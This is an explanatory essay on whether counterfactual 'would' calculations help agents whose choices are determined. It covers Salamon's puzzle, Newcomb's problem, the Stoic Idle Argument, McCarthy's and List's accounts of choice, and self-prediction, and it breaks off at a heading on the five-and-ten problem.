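# Are "would" calculations useful to agents whose choices are already determined, and why are such agents common?

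## What is a "would" calculation, and why is its usefulness a puzzle?

A "would" calculation is an agent's estimate of what would follow if it took a given action. Many agents choose by making these estimates for several actions and comparing them. A chess player, for example, works out what would follow from moving the knight, does the same for the bishop, and makes whichever move looks better. Game-playing programs and scheduling software choose in much the same way.

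The usefulness of "would" calculations is puzzling if determinism is true, meaning that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, including an agent's choices. In a deterministic world, only one of the moves the agent considers can occur, so its other estimates concern events that cannot happen. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether deliberation makes sense in such a world. In 2009 Anna Salamon, who was then working on decision theory for artificial agents, asked whether someone who builds an agent should have it make "would" calculations and, if they do no good, why agents that make them became so common.

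### An agent with three moves

A small program, adapted from an example in Gary Drescher's talk *Transcript: "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation"* (2009), shows the difficulty. Drescher imagined a virtual world run by a computer program that specifies the starting conditions and the rule for computing everything that happens next. In that world, an agent stands with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The fruit is worth 10, the fall is worth −100, and staying put is worth 0, though these numbers are not Drescher's.

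```
1  step     = {"left": -1, "stay": 0, "right": +1}
2  payoff   = {-1: -100, 0: 0, +1: 10}
3  position = 0
4  estimate = {}
5  for move in ["left", "stay", "right"]:
6      estimate[move] = payoff[position + step[move]]
7  output the move with the largest estimate
```

Lines 1 to 3 give the agent a simple model of its surroundings: three squares in a row, with the agent on square 0. Line 4 creates an empty table for the results. The loop at line 5 starts with "left", so line 6 adds −1 to 0, finds the payoff for square −1, and stores −100. Next, "stay" leaves the agent on square 0, and line 6 stores 0. Last, "right" leads to square +1, and line 6 stores 10. Line 7 compares the three numbers and outputs "right".

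The program takes no input and uses no random numbers, so every run produces "right". Yet each run also computes a value for stepping off the cliff. "If the agent stepped left, it would fall" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if a false condition were true. Two thirds of the agent's loop is used to evaluate counterfactuals.

That work does affect the outcome. As Drescher points out, the reasoning about the left-hand step is what ensures that the agent never takes it. Replace −100 with 50 in line 2 and the agent walks off the cliff. (Replace it with −1 and nothing changes, since line 7 depends only on which estimate is largest.) So the estimates matter to this program. The trouble is that a much shorter program does equally well:

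```
1  output "right"
```

An agent's policy is the full mapping from what it may observe to what it does in response. The two programs have the same policy, so the agent ends up on the fruit either way. The equivalence also holds in less simple examples. Suppose the fruit could be on the right or the left, and the agent could see which. An evaluating agent would fill in line 2 from what it saw and then run the loop. A lookup table, which stores a response to each possible input and evaluates no options, would need just two entries, and an outside observer could not tell the two agents apart.

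Drescher holds that an agent that correctly anticipates the results of its possible actions will achieve its goals better than one that acts at random, or one that does nothing in particular on the grounds that the future cannot change. This is surely right, but the one-line program also beats both of those agents without anticipating anything. The comparison therefore does not explain why a designer, or natural selection, would produce the seven-line program when the one-line program behaves identically.

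### Which systems evaluate options

Salamon calls the seven-line kind of agent a could/would/should agent, or CSA. A designer specifies one by supplying a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which the agent treats as actions it "could" take, and an expected payoff U(aᵢ) for each, which the agent treats as what "would" result from taking it. The agent must then search through the payoffs and take the action with the highest one, so a program that computed the three estimates and then output "right" regardless would not be a CSA.

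Many things change the world without making "would" calculations. A river reaches the sea because water runs downhill at each point, and nothing in the river estimates where another course would lead. A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops below a set value, but it doesn't calculate how cold the room would become with the heating off. Evolution has produced eyes and wings without comparing designs in advance. Selection acts against an inferior wing only when organisms that have it leave fewer offspring.

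Drescher made a related distinction between "situation-action machines" and "choice machines", which the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains in Reason's interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to a person who carries a list in a wallet, consults it for important decisions, and does what it says without knowing why. A choice machine predicts the likely outcome of each option and picks according to how much it values those outcomes. In the terms used here, the person with the list has a lookup table and the choice machine is a CSA.

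Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) traces the "could" in "could/would/should" to how simple planning programs search, so the word need not imply that more than one future is physically possible. Such a program starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, and it keeps a growing collection of states that it labels reachable. It has to label its own basic actions reachable first, or it would have nothing to search. It then labels the consequences of reachable states as reachable too: if an agent can throw a rock, and a thrown rock breaks the window, then the agent can break the window. On this account, "I could jump off that cliff, if I chose to" can be true even when the speaker's brain will never make that choice, which makes it physically impossible that the speaker will jump.

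Yudkowsky adds that nobody can write a decision algorithm that simply outputs the only action it can output. Even the one-line program, an apparent counterexample, depended on an evaluation in the programmer's head, because the programmer had to know that the fruit was on the right in order to write it. Whether moving that evaluation into the agent is useful is a separate question.

### Salamon's four puzzle pieces

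Salamon's puzzle has four parts, the first of which is that CSAs are common. People consider alternatives and act on the one that looks best, at least to a first approximation. So do some animals, though far from all, and many decision-making programs. If so many agents have this structure, it is presumably useful.

How common CSAs are is open to dispute, even leaving aside how many animals qualify. In the discussion that followed, critics objected that people often choose an action by gut feeling and come up with the comparison of options afterwards. A programmer could not recall ever having written code that gathered possible steps, evaluated them and executed the best one. Instead, the programmer's code divided situations into cases and prescribed an action for each. But when looking for dessert in the kitchen, the same person did think over what was in the fridge, what would taste better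 and what was about to go off. Salamon's premise still holds, since it requires only that a good many agents evaluate options some of the time. But ordinary software is full of situation-action rules, so CSAs cannot be so useful that every competent system has to be one.

She next argues that a CSA never has several futures available to it. It is a physical system like any other, and it executes a single sequence of movements, some of which observers describe as "examining alternatives" and some as "taking an action". At no moment in a run of the fruit program was "left" going to be the output. This rules out the natural explanation of why "would" calculations are useful, which is that several futures are really available when an agent chooses, and thinking hard gets it the best of them. Many people see no puzzle because they assume this explanation.

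One participant replied that chess does give a player real options, since the rules allow many moves in a given position. That is true, but the rules may allow a move that a given computer, with its given program, will not make. The fact that the other moves are legal does not explain why it helps to evaluate them.

Salamon's definition also allows a CSA to use any made-up list of alternatives and payoffs, which adds to her puzzle. An agent that assigned a payoff of 50 to going off the cliff would still be a CSA, though it would soon die. So the "would"s that help people play chess or cross a road must have some property that made-up ones lack. Accuracy works as that property for the action the agent takes, because the agent can check its estimate against what happens. It is much less clear what the estimates for the other actions are supposed to be accurate about, or how to build an algorithm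 that produces good ones.

All but one of the "would" calculations concern something impossible, and it is not clear how to interpret a question about an impossible event. Dorr illustrates this general difficulty in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* with an example about blinking. Suppose a reader had blinked one more time than she did while reading the last sentence. It is natural to think that the distant past would still have been exactly as it was and that the laws of nature would still have held. But under determinism, that past and those laws together entail that she blinked exactly as often as she did.

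The same conflict arises in the virtual world. Its starting state and rules entail that the agent steps right. Supposing that it steps left, while keeping everything else fixed, produces a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic, including that stepping left earns a fortune. The fruit program avoids this only because line 6 changes the agent's square and ignores the code that will select the move. A chess program is similarly restricted. It calculates from the rules of chess and an assumption about how the opponent replies, and ignores its own circuitry. In both cases a programmer decided beforehand which facts the agent should hold fixed and which it should ignore. A general account of "would" calculations would have to explain what makes such a decision good.

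Another participant gave a deflationary answer to this part of the puzzle, using two functions. Let F(x) be the payoff the agent gets if it takes action x, and let Fₛ(x) be the agent's simulation of F. The agent cannot compute F for an action without taking it, but it can compute Fₛ for as many actions as it likes, so it does not have to visit an impossible world to evaluate an action. The original question remains in a new form, however, because a simulation is good if Fₛ matches F, and the world never produces a value of F for the actions the agent does not take.

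A reader of Salamon's draft thought the whole puzzle poorly motivated, on the ground that there was no other kind of agent to build. The lookup table already answers that. Salamon's own reply concerned the burden of proof. Students who are new to mathematics expect any procedure that sounds reasonable to work. They add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and when a teacher objects they demand to know why they may not. In her view people take the same attitude to "could" and "would". A designer who cannot say what benefit these concepts bring, and which agents lack it, may copy their outward form into a machine and lose whatever made them useful. (Her own partial answer turns on a designer's limited computing power.)

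### Could a pebble be a CSA?

A more damaging objection from the same discussion was that the definition excludes nothing. Someone who knows the laws of physics can compute what a pebble would do under any conditions. They can then list alternatives for it, such as rolling uphill or hovering, assign a value of zero to everything except the lawful path, and declare that the pebble takes the best option. Similarly, a planet "could" have moved differently if the other bodies had had different masses, and it does what the law of gravitation prescribes. If this is enough to make something a CSA, then everything is one, and it makes no sense to ask why some agents are built that way.

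The reply was that a CSA must physically contain representations of its alternatives and of the values it attaches to them. An engineer can find these representations in a chess computer, but the pebble's exist only in the mind of the person describing it that way. Another participant added that physicists can describe the same motion as maximizing any of many different functions, under different constraints, and nothing about a planet singles out one of these functions as its preference.

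This approach seems right, and the fruit program suggests a way to make it more precise. One cell in the computer's memory holds −100. If we overwrite it with 50 just before line 7 runs, the output changes to "left". A pebble has no comparable part that we could change to make it roll uphill.

The reply is still vague about what counts as a representation. The critic was willing to accept it if someone specified which observations would show that a system had considered several alternatives, but nobody did so in general terms. Such observations are easy to specify for chess programs but not for brains, although a defender of the distinction thought neuroscience was beginning to supply the evidence.

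Some cases are intermediate. The critic described a chess program that computes its move directly from the current position by fixed rules, such as "if a bishop is here and more than three pawns are between, move the knight there." To play well, the program would need very good rules, which some earlier process would have had to find by trying out a great many positions. The program would then contain the results of past evaluations without performing any. The critic suspected that people mostly work this way, using heuristics tested by evolution instead of such rules. Salamon's definition excludes this program because it has no list of alternatives when it moves. A different program might list every legal move, score each one from the look of the current board, and take the highest, without ever working out the position a move leads to. The requirement of physical representations does not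 settle whether those scores are estimates of what would happen or merely labels that tend to pick good moves.

### Newcomb's problem

How one interprets the "would"s hardly matters in the fruit program, because the fruit is on the right and the cliff is on the left under every sensible interpretation. Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the interpretation does matter. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces two boxes and may take the opaque box alone or take both. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

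| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the disagreement between two theories of rational choice as one about probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would give the agent the best expectation of the outcome if the agent learned it had been taken. It weights each outcome by the probability of the predictor's forecast conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action the agent expects to cause the best outcome, so its weights may vary from act to act only where the act has a causal influence.

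Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these payoffs it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Under CDT, the choice cannot affect the forecast, because the forecast has already been made. If p is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both.

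Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that this unusual problem rewards irrationality. Salamon took the dispute to be about counterfactuals. One-boxers and two-boxers know the same facts and want the same money, and each takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. They differ only in what they think "would" be in the opaque box if they took only that box.

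## If the choice is already fixed, is there any point in deliberating?

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that it is worth working out what to do. Some ancient critics of determinism argued that deliberating would be pointless in a deterministic world. They were arguing against the Stoics, who held that fate, meaning an unbroken network of causes, settles everything that happens. Philosophers called the critics' argument the *argos logos*, the Idle or Lazy Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all. Cicero reported it in 44 BC in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English.

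### The Idle Argument

A sick person is wondering whether to call a doctor. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, breaks the argument into three premises and a conclusion, which in this case run as follows:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
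3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to recover.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument can be made without the word "fated." Cicero points out that a critic can start instead from the claim that "you will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity, and reach the same conclusion. The argument requires only that there is already a fact about whether the patient recovers, and determinism implies that there is.

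Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, answered that fate joins some events together. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because the conception is fated along with the birth. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he is going to have an opponent. And a patient may be fated to recover by way of calling a doctor, in which case the call is as much a part of fate as the recovery. Ferreira translates a similar example that a later critic, Diogenianus, took from Chrysippus's own book on fate. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a blow. It would be absurd to infer that Hegesarchus may as well fight with his arms down, since the prediction was based on how well he guards himself. (Ferreira thinks Chrysippus used this example against a related objection about praise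 and blame, but it works equally well here.)

These examples differ, since a wrestling match needs an opponent by definition, but people often recover without seeing a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022) infers in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* that Chrysippus must have meant, more broadly, that all the causal factors an event needs in the actual case are fated along with it.

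Chrysippus therefore rejects premise 1, at least for patients who recover because of the doctor. (He can also reject premise 2, for patients who die because they never called one.) Premise 1 seems hard to deny because "whether or not" has two readings. On one reading, the premise means only that a patient fated to recover will recover, whether she in fact calls a doctor or not. That is trivially true, but it is compatible with the doctor having saved her life, so it does not support the conclusion. On the other reading, she would recover if she called and would also recover if she did not. This would make the call pointless, but her being fated to recover is no reason to believe it. The disagreement is about what would have happened to this patient without a doctor.

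Chrysippus did accept that some outcomes are "simple", meaning that they will occur whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is Socrates's death on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example "quite inapt", because the time of Socrates's death depends on what he does. Ferreira describes David Sedley's defence of it: if Socrates had escaped from prison, he might still have died that day, because he fell ill or because the authorities caught him again. Susanne Bobzien objects that this revives the idler's argument, since he can always suppose that his own death is simple too.

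He can, but he could suppose the same thing if determinism were false. Whether or not determinism is true, a cold clears up with or without a doctor, and some infections don't clear up without one. To find out which kind of illness she has, the patient must work out what would happen with a doctor and without one. The Idle Argument doesn't remove the need for that calculation, because its first two premises presuppose the answer.

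### Deliberation as a cause

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around AD 200, applied the argument to deliberation. In a passage that Hildebrandt quotes, he argued that if earlier causes necessitate everything we do, then even after deliberating we must do what we would have done without deliberating, so we gain nothing except the deliberation.

Suppose a walker is about to cross a frozen pond, stops to consider how thick the ice is, and goes around. Even if earlier causes necessitated both the stop and the detour, it does not follow that she would have gone around without stopping to think. Alexander is right about some cases, though, because a walker who always keeps off ponds out of habit would have taken the same path whether or not she deliberated.

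The modern form of Chrysippus's reply is that an agent's evaluation of its options is one of the causes of its action. Earlier causes fix the action through this evaluation rather than bypassing it. Drescher's slogan in *Transcript* is "Inalterability does not imply futility", and he compares choosing with adding up a list of numbers. The sum of 17, 25 and 8 was 50 before anyone added them, but a calculator still really adds them, and it would not display 50 if it skipped the 25.

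Yudkowsky made the same point with a calculator in the discussion of *Possibility and Could-ness*, where one reader suggested that people who deliberate are perhaps like a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is really on autoplay. Another reader replied that the child has no effect on the character in the game, whereas a person's brain almost always causes what the body does. This distinction seems right, and one could test for it. Taking away the child's controller would not change what the character does, but if we interrupt the walker before she has considered the ice, she may well end up in the pond.

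The autoplay comparison may still fit some deliberation. As others in the discussion noted, much verbal reasoning only rationalizes an action the brain has already settled on. In those cases, a different process in the brain selected the action. The modern reply therefore depends on the evaluation coming before the action and influencing it, which may not happen.

Urging people to decide carefully may help cause careful decisions, just as a trainer's shouts might help cause Hegesarchus's good guard. If so, the urging is consistent with telling them that their decisions are determined, although another reader saw a contradiction.

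Alexander had one further version of the argument, which Hildebrandt thinks can survive Chrysippus's reply if someone develops it. Alexander says that people who wrongly reject determinism lose nothing, because they do what they were always going to do, but people who wrongly accept it may stop making an effort and fail to do things they ought to have done. He concludes that, since we cannot tell whether determinism is true, it is safer not to believe it. Hildebrandt adds that this argument can work even if the Stoics are right, as long as ordinary people who believe in determinism could have good reasons to become lazy.

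The first half of this repeats the error in the Idle Argument. Even in a deterministic world, people's beliefs are among the causes of what they do, so a false belief can do harm there too. Correcting the error might even help Alexander, since a belief that makes people lazy would do so whether or not it was true. But he is now warning about the effects of a belief. If the warning is correct, deliberation and effort are valuable, which is the opposite of what the idler wanted to show.

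### What "can" means in a deterministic world

Hildebrandt also discusses Tad Brennan's objection that Chrysippus has not given deliberation a point, because deliberating makes no sense unless the deliberator can choose between at least two options. She answers that two options are possible for the deliberator in the sense that nothing except the deliberator's own nature prevents her from taking either. From the perspective of fate, it was always settled which one the deliberator would take. Several modern authors have tried to define this sense of "can" more exactly.

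In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky treats "could" as a planning algorithm's label for reachable states, and he uses this account to explain why determinism seems to threaten choice. The algorithm also has a label for states that it has ruled out. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they think every action but one should be labeled as ruled out, which conflicts with their sense that several actions are open. Yudkowsky argues that both labels belong to the planner's map of the world, and that people mistake them for features of the world itself. He also warns that "could" sometimes expresses a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that the speaker could have one whenever they wanted to.

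The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that this account leaves out countless things people can do but their brains never list as options, including many absurd ways of jumping off a cliff. He suggested that Yudkowsky refer to the agent's internal state space instead of its algorithm, so that "could" would cover options the agent is able to represent, even if it never considers them.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, treats the world as a set of simple machines that follow fixed rules and send each other signals (McCarthy 2000). To find out what one machine can do, we replace its outgoing signals with ones we choose and see which states the system reaches. This definition of "can" does not refer to what the machine represents.

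In his example, machine 2 is a counter. At each step it adds the number machine 1 sends it and twice the number machine 3 sends it. All three machines start at 0. Machine 1's rules make it send 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while machine 3 always sends 0. The counter reads 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, skipping 1. But if we cut machine 1's wire and send a 1 at the first step instead, the counter reads 1. So machine 1 can bring the counter to 1, but it won't. Machine 3 can't, because machine 1 will send 2 at the first step anyway, and nothing machine 3 sends can lower the total.

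On this definition, what an agent can do depends on its place in the world, not on how it makes decisions. It also depends on where we cut between the agent and the rest of the world. If we cut at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where the nerve signals reach the muscles, he cannot jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut further in, where his decisions leave an imagined "organ of will", he cannot dial the president's secret telephone number, because he does not know it.

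McCarthy thinks each of these notions is useful and sees no need to choose one. If we kept narrowing them, we would end up with a notion in which a person can do only what he actually does, and the word "can" would be superfluous. A fatalist relies on this notion when he says that only one action was ever possible.

A machine can do something in this sense without having any information about its options. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes agents that do have it, and splits their decision process into two parts. One part is a function, Result(a, s), which gives the situation that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s. It covers every action and does not specify which one occurs. The other part selects an action:

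Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers more wealth. Action A₁ would leave him with $2 million and action A₂ with $1 million. Result alone leaves both actions open, but once we add Choose, we can deduce that John takes A₁. His decision process is therefore fully deterministic, even though part of it is a theory that allows either action.

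McCarthy stresses that the situations an agent computes only approximate complete states of the world. "John has $1 million", like the fruit program's model, leaves out whatever will determine which action is taken, so it does not contradict the fact that John will take A₁.

McCarthy also compares his account with the one in Daniel Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003). According to McCarthy, Dennett defines his terms so that some events that occur in a deterministic world are not inevitable, and he holds that evolution has made more and more harmful events "evitable". This gives "the accident could have been avoided" a meaning that does not require two possible futures. McCarthy's example is a species that has eyes but no blink reflex, so objects sometimes injure its corneas. Once it evolves the reflex, such injuries are often evitable. But an animal that blinks by reflex does not compare options,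 so for McCarthy it exercises no free will. It would exercise free will if it weighed the risk to its eyes against the advantages of pushing through a bush.

Christian List accepts that a free agent must have real alternatives. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he requires that such an agent act on beliefs and goals, that it sometimes have several courses of action open to it, and that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. An agent can meet these conditions even if its algorithm is deterministic. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she had several parties to choose from and picked one in the light of her preferences. List argues that explanations of human behaviour like this one have to assume alternatives, and that we often need such explanations. He says the objection that the voter is really just a physical mechanism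 confuses two levels of description.

In an example from McCarthy's earlier paper, superhuman Martians could work out a chess computer's next move by following its electronics. A human player might see only that all but two moves would be disastrous, and be unable to say which of the two the computer will make. McCarthy calls the human's model a nondeterministic approximation to the deterministic program. List would treat the alternatives as more than a gap in the player's knowledge if the best explanation of the computer's play needs them.

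McCarthy and List agree that determinism leaves room for choice, but they would classify some systems differently. A program can play noughts and crosses by comparing moves or by looking up each position in a table. The two programs play identically, but McCarthy ascribes free will only to the one that compares moves. List's test is whether we need to regard a system as an agent in order to understand it, and he counts "instinctive" as well as deliberate evaluation, so he could include systems that McCarthy excludes. List's argument gives observers a reason to talk about an agent's options, but it does not show that the agent benefits from representing them. McCarthy's account is more useful for Salamon's question because it concerns what happens inside the agent.

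McCarthy also proposes a test, which partly meets the demand for observations that would show a system had considered alternatives. An ape can push a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize then bounces down through six baffles, each set to deflect it left or right, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. The experimenter trains it on 32 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible baffle settings. If it then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we could reasonably conclude that it can predict the bounces. This result would rule out a memorized table of the settings, but it would not by itself rule out a shortcut, such as watching only the last baffle, if that happened to be enough.

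### Useful compared with what?

The modern reply shows that an evaluation can affect what happens, but not that an agent is better off for making one. Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder on a slope. Someone has to push the cylinder, but it keeps rolling because of its own shape, and a square block might not roll after the same push. Similarly, as Hildebrandt explains, the sight of a cake leads one person to eat it and another to leave it, depending on their characters. This may be a good account of why an action belongs to the person who does it. But the cylinder rolls without considering whether to stay put, so an agent's nature can cause its behaviour without any "would" calculation.

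Whether evaluation is useful depends on what we compare it with, because agents that don't evaluate could do various things instead. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 patients each. In each group, half have an illness that clears up by itself and half have one that is fatal without a doctor.

| Group | Method | Visits by a doctor | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalists | Never call | 0 | 500 |
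| Evaluators | Work out what would happen with and without a doctor | 500 | 0 |
| Rule-followers | Call if a fever lasts more than three days | 500 | 0 |

In the table, evaluators always predict correctly and only the dangerous illness causes a long fever. Under these assumptions, evaluating is far better than fatalism but no better than following the rule. McCarthy claims that in many environments, animals that compare consequences are more likely to survive than animals that don't. He offers no data, and the claim is much less plausible if the other animals have excellent reflexes.

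Calling a "would" calculation useful in a single case raises a further difficulty, because this is itself a "would" claim about something that, under determinism, could not have happened. Suppose an evaluator thinks about her illness, calls a doctor and recovers. Saying that thinking helped her means that she would have done worse without it. But the past and the laws guaranteed that she would think, and no second patient was exactly like her until that moment and then stayed in bed.

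Chris Leong turned this into a general charge of circularity in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*. He asked why agents do not use crazy counterfactuals, such as one on which the world would explode if he published his post. The natural answer is that agents who used them would get worse results. But to say this, we have to compare how agents with sensible and crazy counterfactuals would do in a range of imagined situations, so we need to know which situations to include. Someone could include only the actual world and a world of unicorns and fountains of gold. We would reject that choice because agents who relied on it would do badly, and this judgment again depends on which situations we take to be possible.

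In Leong's terms, suppose an agent takes a set W of worlds to be possible. It will judge that agents who base their decisions on W choose well, and that agents who use a different set choose badly whenever the difference affects what they do. So it will usually confirm its original view.

Leong does not conclude that counterfactuals are useless. He thinks some circular justification is acceptable, especially if the alternative is a point where no justification is available, and he regards possibility as a basic concept that we need before we can reason at all. Physicists, for example, have to be able to say "imagine a frictionless ball". He accepts that evidence can revise such concepts, as relativity revised the concepts of space and time. But he admits he does not know how to handle circular reasoning in general or how to turn his view into a working theory of counterfactuals. As it stands,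 someone with a strange set W could use the same defence.

Leong later offered $1,000 for the best post on the problem. tailcalled won with *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, arguing that people made up counterfactuals but that causality is real. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and each one's fate depends on how the world works. Selection among them therefore produces something close to true counterfactuals.

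This reply avoids the difficulty about the single patient. One patient can't both think and fail to think, but there can be many real patients of each kind, and anyone can count how many actually survive. The counts would also expose a crazy theory, because patients who expected the world to explode if they called a doctor would not call, and half of them would die.

Comparing patients who think about their illnesses with fatalists does not remove counterfactuals altogether. If the patients who think about their illnesses are also younger, they may survive more often for that reason. A researcher could address this by randomly assigning patients to the groups, but to apply the results to our evaluator, the researcher must still assume that this patient would have fared as the fatalists did if she had been one of them. Similarly, a designer who has tested both kinds of agent knows how those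 agents performed, but she must still estimate how the next one would perform if she built it one way or the other. Her own decision therefore relies on a "would" calculation, although a well-supported one.

If animals that evaluate their options leave more surviving offspring than their neighbours, and the offspring inherit the ability, evaluators become more common even if no one makes that estimate. A comparison of real agents can therefore explain why evaluators are common, even if it cannot justify evaluation to someone who rejects every counterfactual. The explanation holds only if evaluators did better than their actual rivals, some of which may have had good rules.

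## What happens when an agent can predict its own choice?

One participant in the discussion of Salamon's puzzle denied that "would" calculations are counterfactual for the agent making them. While the agent compares its options, it does not know which one it will take, so from its point of view none of them is contrary to fact. For example, when line 6 of the fruit program calculates the payoff of stepping left, nothing in memory records that the output will be "right". If the agent did know what it would do, it would act without calculating.

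A farmer can plan for both rain and a dry day tomorrow, even though only one will happen. An agent that doesn't know what it will do can consider each of its possible actions in the same way. This answers a good part of the puzzle, but it depends on the agent not knowing what it will choose, and some agents may be able to predict themselves.

### How much must a deliberator not know?

Peter van Inwagen argued that deliberation requires more than not knowing what one will do, because anyone who deliberates between two actions believes that he can do either. He imagines a man in a room with two doors, who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which is which. The man can wonder which door is locked, but he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. If this is right, someone who thinks that determinism leaves only one action possible has contradictory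 beliefs whenever she deliberates.

Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom defend weaker conditions, which a determinist can meet. For Kapitan, each option must be open relative to what the agent already believes. Nelkin stresses the agent's belief that her deliberation will explain which action she takes. Pereboom requires that she not be certain what she will do, and that she believe she would normally take whichever action she judged best. The man with two doors fails this last requirement because he thinks one of the doors would not let him out even if he decided to leave by it. A determinist facing two working doors meets it because she believes that whichever door she decides on will open, even though she also believes that the past and the laws of nature allow only one exit. It seems clear that she can deliberate, so the weaker conditions explain van Inwagen's example better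 than his own condition does.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own options. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that she cannot, or at least that a theory of decision should not include such probabilities. One argument is that bets cannot measure them. If we try to measure how confident a woman is that she will order tea by offering her $10 if she does, we give her a reason to order it, so her response reveals what she wants instead of what she expects.

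Alan Hájek answers that the problem lies in using bets to measure confidence, and that an agent can have the confidence anyway. This seems right, since a regular customer can be fairly sure she will order tea and still read the menu. James Joyce also allows agents to assign probabilities to their own choices, but he thinks a deliberating agent need not match these to her earlier evidence, because believing she will do something helps make it true.

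### A machine that defies predictions

An agent might fail to predict a choice because it lacks information or time. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a machine that no amount of either would help with. It is a box with a red light and a green light:

```
1  read the prediction
2  if the prediction is "green": flash red
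3  if the prediction is "red": flash green
```

Anyone could build this box, and it is deterministic. Suppose a predictor knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle, as Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, and must enter its prediction into the box. If it enters "green", line 2 runs and the box flashes red. If it anticipates this and enters "red", line 3 runs and the box flashes green. The box computes a function f with f(green) = red and f(red) = green, and a correct prediction would be an x for which f(x) = x. No such x exists, so a faster predictor would fail too.

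This is compatible with determinism. The complete state of the world determines which light flashes, and that state includes the predictor and whatever leads it to enter "green". A bystander who knows that the predictor will enter "green" can correctly predict red, as long as the box does not receive his prediction.

Ismael also argues that physics prevents anything inside the universe from being Laplace's predictor. In Newtonian physics, any list of past events is compatible with several futures, because other events could have happened that are not on the list. The predictor would therefore have to know that its list was complete. In special relativity, what happens here tomorrow depends partly on influences that cannot have reached us today. The failure with the box does not depend on these points, which may be correct, because it would also occur in a small virtual world whose complete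 code the predictor had read.

Unlike the box, which makes every announced prediction false, some arrangements make every prediction true. Ismael gives the example of a machine that has to answer "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever it displays will be correct. She thinks decisions work similarly. People do not always do what they decide to do, but they always decide what they decide, so evidence does not constrain their answer about what they will decide, and they can pick the answer whose effects they prefer.

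This freedom is also why an agent can't decide what to do by prediction alone. A participant in the 2009 discussion compared the problem to a calculator built to output "whatever I output for 2 + 2", for which 7 is as correct as 4. Similarly, an agent that did whatever it predicted could predict that it would walk off the cliff, and then do so without having made an error. To prefer the fruit, it needs a way to rank the self-fulfilling predictions, and "would" calculations provide one.

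### Can an agent finish predicting itself?

The red and green box makes predictions fail by doing something other than what was predicted. A different claim is that an agent cannot finish predicting its choice before making it. Ismael discusses Seth Lloyd's version of this claim. Lloyd argued that no general method tells an agent whether it will ever reach a decision, and that predicting the decision takes at least as much computing as simulating the whole process. Ismael replies that computing power is irrelevant, because a person who could simulate her decision quickly could use the result to do the opposite.

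That reply works only for people who tend to defy predictions. If an agent ignores predictions or goes along with them, it matters whether the prediction can finish before the agent chooses.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a post its author published without endorsing, gives a proof that no subroutine can correctly predict the choice of every decision algorithm. Suppose a subroutine D could. We could then write an algorithm that calls D on itself and takes a different action from the one D returns, so D would be wrong about that algorithm. But as a reader replied, many particular algorithms are still easy to predict, possibly including the reader's own.

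The fruit program is one of these. We could add a line at the top that prints "the output will be right", and it would be true on every run. Self-prediction fails if an agent starts each decision by running an exact copy of itself, because the copy starts by running another copy, and so on. An agent can avoid this by reasoning about its code without running it. If a program counts to a billion and then outputs "right", we can know the output without waiting for it to count. An agent that can prove theorems about its own code may therefore learn what it will do while it is still deciding.

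### The five-and-ten problem

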